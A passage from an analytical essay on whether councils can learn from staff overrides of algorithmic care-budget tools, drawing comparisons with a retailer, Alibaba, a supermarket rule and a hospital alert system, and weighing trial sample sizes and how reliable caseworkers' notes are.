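A council setting care budgets would find it much harder to learn from outcomes. Packing takes minutes, and the car-parts retailer had its results in a year. More hours of care might prevent Mrs Allen from falling, but she might not have fallen for years anyway, and her health and housing also affect the risk.

Councils also have fewer cases. If a better model cut the share of clients who enter a care home within a year from 20% to 17%, a trial would need about 2,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The council that Burke and Hancock studied had data on 2,257 older clients.

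It would also be hard for a council to ignore randomly chosen overrides, as the retailer did. If Mrs Allen's extra night-time hours met an eligible need, an English council that withheld them for an experiment would break its legal duty to her.

A council could easily copy Alibaba's method by predicting which budgets staff will raise and raising them in advance, but this would be risky. Although the override rate would fall, no simple measure, such as the time a task takes, would show whether clients were better off. Because the predictions would be based on past decisions rather than client outcomes, they would also anticipate cuts that managers make to save money. It would be safer to use the predictions to find groups of cases in which staff often change the budget, so that designers can look for a missing question or a wrong price.

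The supermarket rule suggests automating a regular adjustment only if the designers can name what the model left out and agree that it belongs in the budget. If social workers keep adding money for carers' travel to remote villages, the council can check the mileage and add it to the formula. The council would have to decide whether to pay for outings before automating the hours for Mrs Allen's church and lunch club.

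Fault reports carry over best to care allocation, because a designer can often confirm a fault without waiting for an outcome. If a worker writes that the tool priced one carer when the form said two, somebody can check the calculation that afternoon. After correcting the tool, the council can quickly test the repair by seeing whether the complaints stop, though it still can't measure the effect on clients.

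Reading the explanations would also be manageable. If a council changed 2,000 budgets a year and somebody spent five minutes on each explanation, the work would take about 167 hours. Five minutes is far longer than the Boston team has for each case, but care notes would need the extra time because they have to cover a person's circumstances as well as a fault in the software.

But councils would have to read the notes more sceptically than hospitals do. A doctor who types "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" can dismiss the alert whatever the comment says, and so has little reason to make up a complaint. Mrs Allen's worker may need a manager to approve the extra hours, and so may give whichever reason is most likely to get them approved. If managers approve hours for safety but not for company, workers may write that a client is at risk of falling when the client mainly needs company.
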